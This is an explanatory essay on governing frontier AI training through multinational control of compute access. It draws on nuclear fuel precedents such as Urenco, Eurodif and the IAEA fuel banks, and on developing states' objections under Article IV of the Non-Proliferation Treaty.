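# Multinational control of compute access as a model for governing frontier AI training

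## What is being proposed, and the basic terms

Multinational control of compute access is a proposed way of governing the most capable AI systems through the hardware that their developers need. "Compute" means computing power, which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Firms in a few supplier states make those chips, and almost everybody else has to buy or rent them. Under the proposal, several states would jointly own or manage the compute behind the largest training runs, or at least share a veto over its use. Users elsewhere would be guaranteed compute for all other uses, provided they let inspectors check how they use it. No such arrangement exists yet.

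The bargain comes from nuclear energy. A plant that enriches uranium (raises the share of the isotope uranium-235) can make reactor fuel or, if its operators enrich the uranium further, material for a bomb. So states with such plants offered fuel to states without them in exchange for inspections and some restraint. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the version in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, while states with nuclear weapons promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology, and the sharing depends on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Writers on AI have also adopted the idea of guaranteed supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reviewing earlier proposals, mentions an access body modeled on the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose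 suppliers cut them off.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) briefly adapts the nuclear governance model to AI. The United States and its allies would form the core, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits (especially with the Global South), and to coordinate, partly through export controls, so that outsiders cannot undercut the members. The proposal depends on the power to cut a state off from chips and data centres. O'Keefe concedes that the nuclear analogy is weak in one respect, because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Most countries go without weapons-grade uranium, but nobody can sensibly ask them to go without AI chips, so the restraint has to fall on something narrower. The usual candidate is the frontier training run, meaning a training run among the largest yet carried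 out.

The other half of the bargain is the access guarantee, a binding promise to supply any user who meets the stated conditions, even when the usual supplier would rather refuse for political reasons. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, thinks this half is decisive because most nations will reject a binding regime on extreme risks if it looks like a way for the leading nations to shut others out. This is a political judgement, supported mainly by the example of the nuclear treaty, where the restrictions also had to be accompanied by a promise.

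### Training a model and running one

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training, usually the stage of development that uses the most computing power, sets the values of those weights. Software feeds the network a batch of text and has it predict each next token, a fragment of a word. The software then measures the error, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced it, makes all the changes and moves on to the next batch. The model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 501.3 billion weights and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Post-training follows, using selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

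Training takes many chips at once partly because the arithmetic would keep a single chip busy for thousands of years. It also needs more memory than one chip has. At two bytes each, Beam's weights fill about a terabyte, more than twelve times what fits on an H100, the Nvidia chip the field uses as its standard unit for counting compute, and training needs much more memory for intermediate results. Chips can divide a batch among themselves, but they have to pool their corrections before any of them can start on the next one, so a slow connection leaves the whole group idle. Developers therefore pack the chips together with very fast links, forming a cluster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

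The physical bulk of these installations makes compute attractive to regulators. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that such an installation is hard to hide, that inspectors can count its chips, and that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are very easy to copy. The compute supply chain also has chokepoints, steps that only a few firms or states can perform.

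Running a finished model is called inference. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and one user's question does not have to wait for another's. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a popular service runs many copies, and most AI compute goes to inference. Sastry and colleagues also cite estimates of 80 to 90% from Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. These shares are rough, because they are several years old and describe the companies' own workloads, but they suggest that a rule aimed at frontier training could leave most everyday use of AI chips alone.

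Both jobs run on the same hardware. A cluster that a government acquires for its hospitals and tax offices could train a model instead, if the links between the chips are fast enough. Breakout means using a facility, openly or in secret, for a purpose that the agreement restricts.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference. Reflection AI ran it for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, and the model produced over 100 million rollouts, or attempts at tasks. Producing these attempts is inference, and only the later adjustment of the weights is training in the narrow sense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and from extra compute at the time of use. A definition of training that covered only pre-training would therefore miss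 a growing part of what makes a model capable.

### Counting the operations

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and a simple product gives it:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real training job achieves. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) attributes the shortfall to memory bandwidth, network delays and software overhead. Time is in seconds.

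For the H100, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) quotes Nvidia's peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, which rounds to 10¹⁵. The usual assumption is that training achieves 40% of peak. This fits the 38 to 43% that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* cites for Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes the same 40% for the largest training runs. Smaller jobs can do better. *Deep Ignorance* reports a measured 558 × 10¹² FLOP per second, about 56% of peak, for training that it sized at 128 chips. For large runs, 40% of 10¹⁵ gives a working figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each H100-class chip.

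At that speed, one chip would take about 7,900 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a common threshold in regulation. Finishing in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 chips. In the same 90 days, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 320 chips, and a run of 10²² FLOP would need three or four.

The assumptions can change the answer by a factor of two or three. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, sixteen H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak doubles to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and if utilisation also rises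 to 50%, the same chips reach that level in about a week.

The newer B300 chip, used in the GB300, has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. A rule that converts new chips into "H100 equivalents" by peak speed would count each B300 as more than two H100s, which is accurate only if developers reach about the same utilisation on both chips.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, uses the formula in reverse, fixing the total compute and the duration and solving for the number of chips. Its estimates range from a little over 2,200 A100s (the H100's predecessor) for 90 days to some 350 H100s for 150 days. The first implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the study's own inputs imply about 5 × 10²⁴ for the second. The two totals would agree if the 350 H100s ran for 90 days, so one of the labels may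 be wrong. The H100 figure also assumes the chip's 8-bit peak speed and 55% utilisation. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days takes about 950 H100s. Any of these runs would be a small fraction of the size of a frontier run, and within reach of a middle-income state that can get the chips.

### Tiers of activity and tiers of states

"Two-tier" can mean two things in this debate. A scheme with tiers of activity restricts large training runs but not small ones, and applies this rule to every state. A scheme with tiers of states allows some countries to do what others may not.

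The draft by Scher and colleagues sets compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which extra rules apply. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. (A two-tier arrangement following the nuclear model would instead allow the largest runs in jointly controlled facilities.) The limits apply equally to everyone on paper, but they would block the Brazilian or Mexican model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while developers in the United States and China have already trained models above the ban threshold and the draft is meant to preserve the use of current AI. The United States and China would also be the only initial members of its executive council. Stauffacher also wants the same rule for American, Chinese, European and open models, but sets the threshold at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and adds a test of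 demonstrated capability. Brazil and Mexico could then train their model without seeking permission. A state outside the blocs therefore has good reason to prefer a uniform rule, and equally good reason to care where the threshold is set and who can change it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a Secure Chips Agreement that divides states into tiers. A new international agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI, meaning the declarations, monitoring and inspections that check whether a facility serves its agreed purpose. Only states that the agency finds compliant could import the most advanced chips in quantity. The effects would reach well beyond frontier training, because large-scale inference needs the same chips, and an uncertified state would lose access to them however modest its plans. Belfield argues that the exclusion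 need not last, because a state that comes into compliance gets access, whereas American export controls at the time of writing offered China no such path. He also concedes that critics may think it unfair to let only some states hold a dangerous capability, and that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the limits.

The United Arab Emirates has since changed tiers by another route. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 the US Department of Commerce moved the country into Country Group A:5, a more favoured category under its export rules. A single supplier both drew and revised these tiers. The revision favoured the Emirates, but a state whose access depends on such a list has no assurance that the next revision will also favour it. An access guarantee is supposed to provide that assurance.

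### Two senses of "non-aligned"

Written in lower case, "non-aligned" describes a state that has not committed itself to either the American or the Chinese technology bloc. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* uses a related term, "bridge powers", for countries that it urges to act together before a two-bloc structure becomes fixed. The two terms overlap only partly, since the paper cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, and many of the states behind them are formal allies of the United States.

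The Non-Aligned Movement is an organisation of about 120 states, founded during the Cold War by countries that declined to join either the American or the Soviet camp. Membership is a poor guide to a country's position on AI today. India helped to found the Movement and the United Arab Emirates belongs to it, yet both have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Brazil is only an observer in the Movement, but arguably fits the modern sense of "non-aligned" better than either.

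Joining an American initiative such as Pax Silica does not give a country a share in running it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia in the related US export programme. Signatories are therefore favoured customers, whereas multinational control of the kind proposed in the nuclear schemes would give several states ownership, management or a veto.

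### The working parts

Any arrangement for multinational control of compute access has five parts: the input that the states control, the body that controls it, the guarantee to everyone else, the line between permitted and restricted training, and the response to a breach. These parts affect one another. O'Keefe warns, for instance, that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a state leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and model weights. The more compute a guarantee places on a member's territory, the more that member would hold if it left.

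## How nuclear fuel was placed under multinational arrangements

States have already tried most of these parts on uranium, and they concentrated on enrichment.

### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need about 3.5% uranium-235, while weapons usually use about 93%. These figures come from the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640, 2005). Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, had asked the expert group that wrote it to re-examine joint control of the fuel cycle, the steps from enriching uranium to disposing of used fuel.

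Most new plants enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in cylinders at high speed. Molecules with the heavier isotope drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. The operators draw that gas off, pass it to the next centrifuge, and repeat this through a long series called a cascade. The machines themselves do not limit how far operators can enrich the uranium.

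Reactor fuel is also closer to weapons-grade uranium than its percentage of uranium-235 suggests. If a perfect plant started with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and lost none of the seven, it would reach 3.5% by removing 800 of the other atoms. Removing another 165 would bring the mixture to 20%, a level that research reactors use, and removing fewer than 30 more would bring it to 93%, which is weapons-grade. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, so engineers measure effort in separative work units (SWU), which account for the losses. Using that measure, the IAEA group estimated that making reactor fuel takes six-tenths of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and that enriching to 20% takes nine-tenths.

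The group judged that enough centrifuges to make material for one weapon would fit in a good-sized office conference room, and that an established plant could make this amount in as little as a few months if its operators wanted to and nobody restrained them. In 2005, thirteen countries had enrichment plants, and five of them had plants outside IAEA safeguards.

Most states that wanted a bomb, though, set up dedicated weapons programmes instead of using civil plants, and the group found only a few cases in which civil facilities had helped. Giving civil enrichment plants several owners therefore closes only one of the routes to a bomb. That route is still worth closing, partly because a declared plant can hide a secret one by providing an innocent explanation for trained staff, unusual purchases and stray traces of enriched uranium.

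### Forty years of proposals

The earliest and most radical proposal was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, produced in 1946 by an American committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal. According to Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), it called for a United Nations authority to own all uranium deposits and all fissile material, the material that can sustain a chain reaction. For all states alike, the report divided nuclear work into dangerous activities, which only the authority could carry out, and safe ones, which nations could pursue under licence.

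Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan would eventually have treated all states alike, but it failed partly because the United States would have kept its advantage in the meantime.

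President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute some of their uranium and fissile material to a bank, and a new international agency would guard the stock and allot it to medicine, agriculture and electricity. The agency was founded as the IAEA in 1957, but the bank never became its main business, and supplier states mostly dealt directly with their customers. Several times in the 1960s, the United States transferred ownership of research reactor fuel to the IAEA, which then transferred ownership to the recipient country without ever handling the fuel. Meanwhile, Eisenhower's programme helped spread civil nuclear knowledge widely, which made the original worry worse.

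Interest in joint plants revived after India set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974, when the oil crisis had led governments to expect many new reactors. The main concern was reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel, because plutonium can also be used in bombs. The United States also pressed particular countries to accept the idea. It insisted that Iran open a planned reprocessing plant to other states and invite Pakistan to join, according to a study by the Russian nuclear analyst Anton Khlopkov in Yudin's volume.

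An IAEA study of 1975–77 found a strong economic case for regional nuclear fuel centres. Countries with fairly large nuclear programmes could cut their investment in reprocessing by 40 to 60% if they shared a plant, and for small programmes the regional cost might be a third of the national one or less. The study assumed a uranium price of $40 a pound and estimated that even a shared plant would lose money at $30. The price fell below $30 (in 1975 dollars) three years after the study ended, and nobody ever built a regional centre.

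The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–80) concluded that no type of fuel cycle was inherently safer than the others and that technical measures could not make up for weak institutions. A group on international plutonium storage (1978–82) reached no consensus. The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply (1980–87) then considered emergency arrangements, including an international fuel bank and a "safety net" of suppliers who would stand in for one another. It could not agree on these, and many members without nuclear power refused to accept a piecemeal deal before the committee had settled general principles of cooperation. A United Nations conference in 1987 also ended without specific conclusions, after seven years of preparation.

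Most of these ideas would have worked technically. The IAEA group thought they failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a state had to promise to take part. The slowdown in nuclear construction then made them much less urgent. A 1997 symposium had already pointed to another reason: governments wanted political legitimacy and public support from a joint plant, while the industry wanted to be able to build one and sell its output at a profit.

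### The expert group's scheme

The 2005 group classified arrangements by who would own the plants. States could give assurances of supply without sharing ownership, convert existing national plants into multinational ones, or build new joint plants.

Placing existing enrichment plants under multinational control needs no new construction and may bring inspectors into plants that had none. But a customer who fears a political cut-off would want several such plants in politically diverse countries, and most existing plants were in nuclear-weapon states or states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Building new joint plants would let partners pool money and expertise, and a mixed staff would make it harder to divert material unnoticed. But more people would learn how to enrich uranium unless the partners restricted access to the technology, and the new plants would have to sell into a market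 with no shortage.

The group favoured voluntary participation. A rule that only multinational plants may enrich uranium would alter the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Article IV recognises every party's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology. In a voluntary scheme, the recipient would renounce sensitive plants for at least the length of its supply contract and accept the strictest safeguards in use at the time. Not all members thought such arrangements were desirable or even feasible, so their report comments on a range of options without jointly recommending every one.

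Apart from weapons, the group gave four motives for building a national enrichment plant: to depend less on foreigners, to escape suppliers who had proved unreliable, to gain prestige and industrial spin-offs, and to produce more cheaply or gain a commercial edge. An assurance of supply addresses the first two motives but offers nothing to a government that wants its own industry. The group thought such a government would need other inducements, such as trade benefits or security guarantees.

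### Who stands behind the promise

For assurances without ownership, the group described three levels, which differ in who makes the promise.

At the lowest level, the guarantee of supply comes from companies that run enrichment plants. They promise, singly or together, to provide capacity to a state whose government has agreed not to build its own. The promise takes effect if the state's intended provider refuses to serve it, for reasons the group did not specify. This arrangement is easy to set up and spreads no know-how, but somebody has to pay for idle capacity, and a company cannot bind its government. Supplier states also hold prior consent rights, which let them decide whether nuclear material may go to a given customer, and the arrangement leaves customers just as dependent on that consent.

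A consortium of governments could guarantee the supply instead, with the companies acting on its instructions. Each government would either pass a law giving it a claim on enrichment capacity in specified circumstances, or buy that capacity in advance by contract. The members would negotiate what those circumstances were. The recipient would have to meet the group's general conditions for voluntary schemes, which were to have no sensitive plants of its own during the contract and to accept full safeguards. Government backing would make the guarantee stronger because governments can pay for a reserve. But it would do little to reassure a state that distrusts the governments concerned, which would largely be the same supplier states.

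The highest level makes the IAEA the guarantor. It has the most precise trigger of the three, since the agency would act only when a normal supply contract had broken down for non-commercial reasons. It also has the strictest conditions. A recipient would have to be in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors the wider access they need to look for undeclared activities, and probably renounce both enrichment and reprocessing. The IAEA might own the uranium itself, but the group thought it more likely that the agency would hold back-up agreements with supplier countries, so that one could step in if another failed to deliver.

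The IAEA's Board of Governors would have to approve an IAEA guarantee, so, as the group noted, a recipient would have to deal with 35 governments instead of one or a few. The group left open the grounds on which the Board could refuse, whether a state it refused could go to arbitration, and who would be liable if deliveries failed.

The IAEA group expected customers to have their own demands, including a diverse set of suppliers, a reserve large enough for an emergency, a price close to the market's, and material free of any single state's consent rights. They would also want a quick and non-discriminatory decision on release, and a neutral process for judging whether a state was in good standing. That last demand matters a great deal, because the body that judges good standing in effect controls which states get fuel.

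The group also saw a weakness in any "virtual" bank, one that consists only of suppliers' promises. The uranium would stay in the countries least trusted by worried customers. Keeping a physical stock elsewhere avoids this problem but requires buying and guarding the uranium.

### Urenco and Eurodif

Two multinational European companies had by then enriched uranium for decades. Their founders wanted a secure and affordable fuel supply and did not set them up to prevent proliferation. Both companies show what partners can share and what they may prefer to withhold.

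Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company with an enrichment plant in each country, at Capenhurst, Almelo and Gronau. The three governments had ratified its founding Treaty of Almelo by 1971. They sit on a Joint Committee that controls safeguards, secrecy, site selection, technology transfer and the suitability of customers, and Urenco can sell to third countries only if all three agree. The company handles investment and sales. The IAEA group thought this separation of politics from commerce had served Urenco well.

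All the partners had access to the technology. They had planned to develop a single centrifuge together, but each had already spent heavily on its own, and in 1974 they agreed to let the national designs continue. The partners began with equal shares in every plant, moved to two-thirds national ownership in the mid-1970s and later to 90%, and eventually put all the plants back under one owner. Because an enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive at the time, they used the joint structure to place the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, with an international team to run it.

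Since 1993 Urenco has designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and done centrifuge research in Germany. The treaty lets a member leave on a year's notice once ten years have passed. A departing country could keep its existing plant running, but it would have trouble making centrifuges for a new one.

Five countries took part in Eurodif (France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran), but its only plant was in France. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older process in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride through porous membranes. Molecules with the lighter isotope pass through only a little faster, so reaching reactor grade takes over a thousand stages. Each partner's share of the investment entitled it to the same share of the enriched uranium. Only France held the membrane technology, and it also managed and operated the plant.

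Eurodif spread less know-how than Urenco because its partners bought fuel without learning how to enrich uranium. Its Italian and Spanish shareholders had a claim on the fuel but no occasion to train people in enrichment. Urenco gave all three partners equal access to new centrifuge technology, so more staff and contractors had knowledge worth stealing. One of them, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s, where the country's enrichment programme drew on them.

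Some of the difference lies in the technology. By the IAEA group's figures, a diffusion plant needs about 3,000 megawatts of electricity to produce 10 million SWU a year, as much as several large power stations supply. A state that had learned Eurodif's secrets would therefore have struggled to hide a diffusion plant of its own. Centrifuges are easier to hide because they need little power or space. Urenco has since adopted Eurodif's rule for new ventures, which lets it put a plant in another country, as it planned to do in the United States, without giving that country access to the sensitive technology. Eurodif's operator chose Urenco centrifuges to replace its ageing French plant.

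The arrangement also had disadvantages for Eurodif's partners. They had to take and pay for their share of the uranium whether they needed it or not. Italy, with 23% of production, could not use its share after its nuclear programme slowed, and tried to change the terms. Iran, in similar difficulty, got most of its initial investment back. The French share grew as a result, and the company became less multinational. When the plant had to change technology, the partners had to trust France's confidential assessment of the technical risks without seeing it. The group credited Eurodif with giving "irrevocable security of supply" to its European partners, but not to Iran, whose participation ended.

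The group concluded that Urenco's model suits partners who already have know-how, while Eurodif's suits ventures in which most partners lack it. A newcomer would therefore normally be offered a share of the output but little say over the plant. Russia followed this pattern in 2007, when it founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, with Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, members get assured access to enrichment but no sensitive technology, and they remain free to develop their own fuel cycle programmes. Armenia and Ukraine joined later.

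### The reserves in Kazakhstan and at Angarsk

IAEA members can draw on two physical reserves of low-enriched uranium as a last resort. One belongs to the agency and is held at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Russia maintains the other at Angarsk, on the same site as the enrichment centre but as a separate scheme. The United States also keeps its own reserve, and Britain led a proposal for governments to promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts.

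| | IAEA bank, Oskemen | Russian reserve, Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | 120 tonnes, enriched to at most 4.95% |
| Available since | October 2019 (full stock that December) | February 2011 |
| Cost | About $150 million, including 20 years of operation | Uranium worth about $250 million in March 2010 and over $300 million that December |
| Who pays | Voluntary donors | Russia, including storage, security and safeguards |
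| Who may apply | IAEA members with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no safeguards issue before the Board | IAEA members that meet their non-proliferation obligations |
| Trigger | Exceptional disruption, with no other way to obtain the uranium | Disruption for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical |

The IAEA supplies the stock and the rules for the Kazakh bank, and estimates that the uranium could power a large city for three years. The funding began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that governments found another $100 million. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان.. هل يصبح المحطة الختامية لليورانيوم الإيراني؟* (2026) lists the other contributions as $49.54 million from the United States, about $32 million from the European Union,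 $10 million each from the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, $5 million from Norway and $400,000 from Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia names the same donors and adds that Kazakhstan also contributed by hosting the bank. With the NTI's $50 million, the total is about $157 million, slightly more than Al Bayan's rounded figure of $150 million. This is consistent with the pledges of about $125 million and €25 million that the IAEA's *Russia Inaugurates World's First Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* recorded in December 2010.

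A state that qualifies for the Kazakh stock signs a supply agreement with the agency. According to the IAEA (2017), the agreement limits the uranium to power-reactor fuel and forbids any use in weapons. The uranium then leaves in cylinders by train for a plant that can make it into fuel. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and Al Bayan reports that transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017 were part of setting up the bank. The agency owns the uranium, but shipments on those routes still need permission from Russia or China.

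A state that suppliers have shut out can apply to the IAEA for uranium from the reserve at Angarsk. The IAEA's director general can then contract with Russia for its release, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*. The applicant pays the prevailing spot price, and the IAEA says that the proceeds go towards replenishing the stock. This arrangement addresses two of the 2005 group's worries. The Board authorised the director general in advance to sign agreements with user states and, according to NTI, approved a model agreement for them, so an applicant should not have to start a new negotiation with the Board's 35 member governments. Yudin records that Russia also guaranteed in advance that it would issue the export licences.

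The store's location in Russia is a harder problem to solve. Russia had about 20 million of the world's 50 million SWU of annual enrichment capacity in 2005, so it is one of the suppliers a customer might have a dispute with. A state that other suppliers had refused could probably buy from Russia in the ordinary way. If Russia refused, the state would have to rely on the agreement with the IAEA to get uranium out of the store.

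Neither reserve requires states to give up national enrichment, the main concession that the 2005 group had expected. In the discussions that followed, Yudin reports, supplier and non-supplier states agreed that joint mechanisms should not require this of anyone. The IAEA accordingly describes its bank as consistent with every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and its published conditions call for a comprehensive safeguards agreement but do not mention the Additional Protocol. Governments built the guarantee only after separating it from the restraint it was meant to secure. The fuel bank therefore contains only one tier, which weakens its use as an example of a working two-tier arrangement.

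Reactors run on finished fuel assemblies, and each reactor design needs its own kind. Yudin (2009) points out in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that a state with guaranteed uranium still has to find someone to make it into fuel, and that a backup for this step would be more complicated to organise. The 2005 group had explained that a bank would nonetheless hold hexafluoride because it keeps for long periods, is easy to transport and, unlike finished assemblies, suits any customer. However, hexafluoride is also the most convenient form for further enrichment.

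### Whether any state has used them

There is no sign that any state has drawn on either reserve, but the evidence is thin. The IAEA reports no release of uranium in its descriptions of the Kazakh bank and of Angarsk, but it does not state that there has been none. The most direct evidence is in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, which reports that, according to the Ulba plant that hosts the Kazakh bank, nobody had requested uranium since the bank became operational in December 2019. The report gives the date as 21 August without a year, so it leaves at least the most recent period uncovered, and it concerns only the Kazakh stock.

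If the market works, the reserves should go unused. Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, found the situation for which the Angarsk reserve exists "hard to imagine", according to World Nuclear News. World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* quotes a sharper objection, that nobody had explained why governments would deny fuel to a state that kept its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. This is a good objection to a bank that consists of supply promises, but it has less force against the Kazakh bank, where the IAEA already owns the uranium and does not need suppliers to change their minds.

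The record would also look the same if the reserves had deterred governments from cutting off supply for political reasons. Or some states may have had trouble with suppliers and not applied, because they did not meet the conditions, lacked a fuel manufacturer, or doubted that they would get a fair hearing. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the lack of applicants, nor can we conclude that the guarantee would hold, since no one has yet had to judge an applicant's good standing during a dispute or move the uranium across a border that a neighbour would rather keep closed.

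The fact that the reserves have not been used does not show how many national enrichment plants they have prevented. A government could drop its plans because it trusted the bank, without ever needing to withdraw fuel, or because commercial fuel was cheap, which is the simpler explanation in most cases.

### What the working arrangements depended on

Urenco and Eurodif lasted because their members wanted enriched uranium and gained by sharing its cost. Joint ownership alone did not sustain Eurochemic, which thirteen European countries founded in 1959 to reprocess used fuel. Its plant at Mol, in Belgium, ran from 1966 to 1975. By then Europe had too much reprocessing capacity, the members' chemical industries preferred to work separately with national subsidies, and a company that needed several governments to agree on its budget could not compete. The IAEA group also concluded from Italy's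 trouble with Eurodif that a multinational plant needs a solid economic justification, just as a national one does.

The reserves depend on a market that was already working before they opened. In 2004 world demand for enrichment was about 38 million SWU, well below the 50 million that plants could produce in a year. The group cites a nuclear power plant in Finland that bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. Both suppliers and customers insisted that a reserve must not disturb this trade, so it can be used only after the trade has failed. Yudin thought in 2009 that, for the same reason, backup supply was only a modest incentive, and that customers would care more about a share in ownership, decisions and profits, or an offer to take away their used fuel.

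The size of the Kazakh bank fits this limited purpose. Its ninety tonnes can temporarily supply one customer, perhaps a few, while other sellers keep operating. It would make little difference in a general shortage, since the world had 439 power reactors in 2008.

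## Why many non-aligned states distrusted the nuclear proposals

Many of the states that the fuel reserves were supposed to reassure opposed them at first. They based their legal objection on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Article IV and the treaty's bargain

Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, as long as they keep their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. It also commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Because the article does not mention enrichment, governments have argued over whether the right includes it. In February 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed that the leading exporters guarantee fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He said that no state needed either technology to use nuclear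 energy peacefully, which implied that a state could give up both without losing anything the treaty promised it.

The IAEA expert group of 2005 disagreed. It held that the drafters had worded Article IV specifically to prevent anyone from reinterpreting the treaty to restrict peaceful technology, and that the negotiating history confirmed that each party in good standing could choose its own fuel cycle. The group said a compulsory ban on national enrichment would change the treaty's "bargain", because it would take back part of what states without nuclear weapons had received for agreeing not to acquire them.

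The group thought governments could still agree on a ban in a wider negotiation. States without nuclear weapons would probably insist that the ban cover every state and every plant, and that the nuclear-weapon states first take further steps towards disarmament. They might also demand a verifiable treaty against producing fissile material for weapons, which would stop both the nuclear-weapon states and any states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that joined it from enriching uranium for bombs. Negotiations on such a treaty were already stalled in 2005.

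### The objections

Almost all the proposals for joint control came from current or would-be suppliers, as Yudin pointed out in a 2010 study of trust written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). His study includes two statements from non-supplier states. Leslie Gumbi, a South African ambassador, summarised their views at a UNIDIR seminar in March 2009, and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, addressed the IAEA's Board of Governors three months later.

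The Group of 77 rejected the description of enrichment as "sensitive" and opposed any scheme designed to discourage states from developing their own fuel cycle, even if they kept their legal right to do so under Article IV. Careful drafting could not fully meet this objection, because the guarantee was offered mainly to discourage national enrichment.

The Group also expected suppliers to attach political conditions or evade their promises. The proposed reserves would release fuel only if a supplier had cut it off for political reasons, so the supplier could claim a technical or commercial cause and try to block the release inside the IAEA. A state would also be ineligible while the Board was considering a specific report on its safeguards. The Group said that the agency had issued some of these reports in response to allegations and had used others to ask states for more than they legally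 owed. A state could therefore lose its guarantee over an unproven accusation. The Kazakh bank nevertheless kept a version of this eligibility condition.

Some states also feared that the guarantee would become a new export-control cartel. The United States had created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in direct response to India's 1974 explosion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. By 2010 the group had 45 members, and its guidelines restricted more technology than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Bush wanted it to refuse enrichment equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement complained of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and asked for controls that all states could help to run. States including Brazil, Egypt, Iran and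 Malaysia spoke against Bush's proposal there. Gumbi later warned against letting the fuel proposals themselves become an export-control regime.

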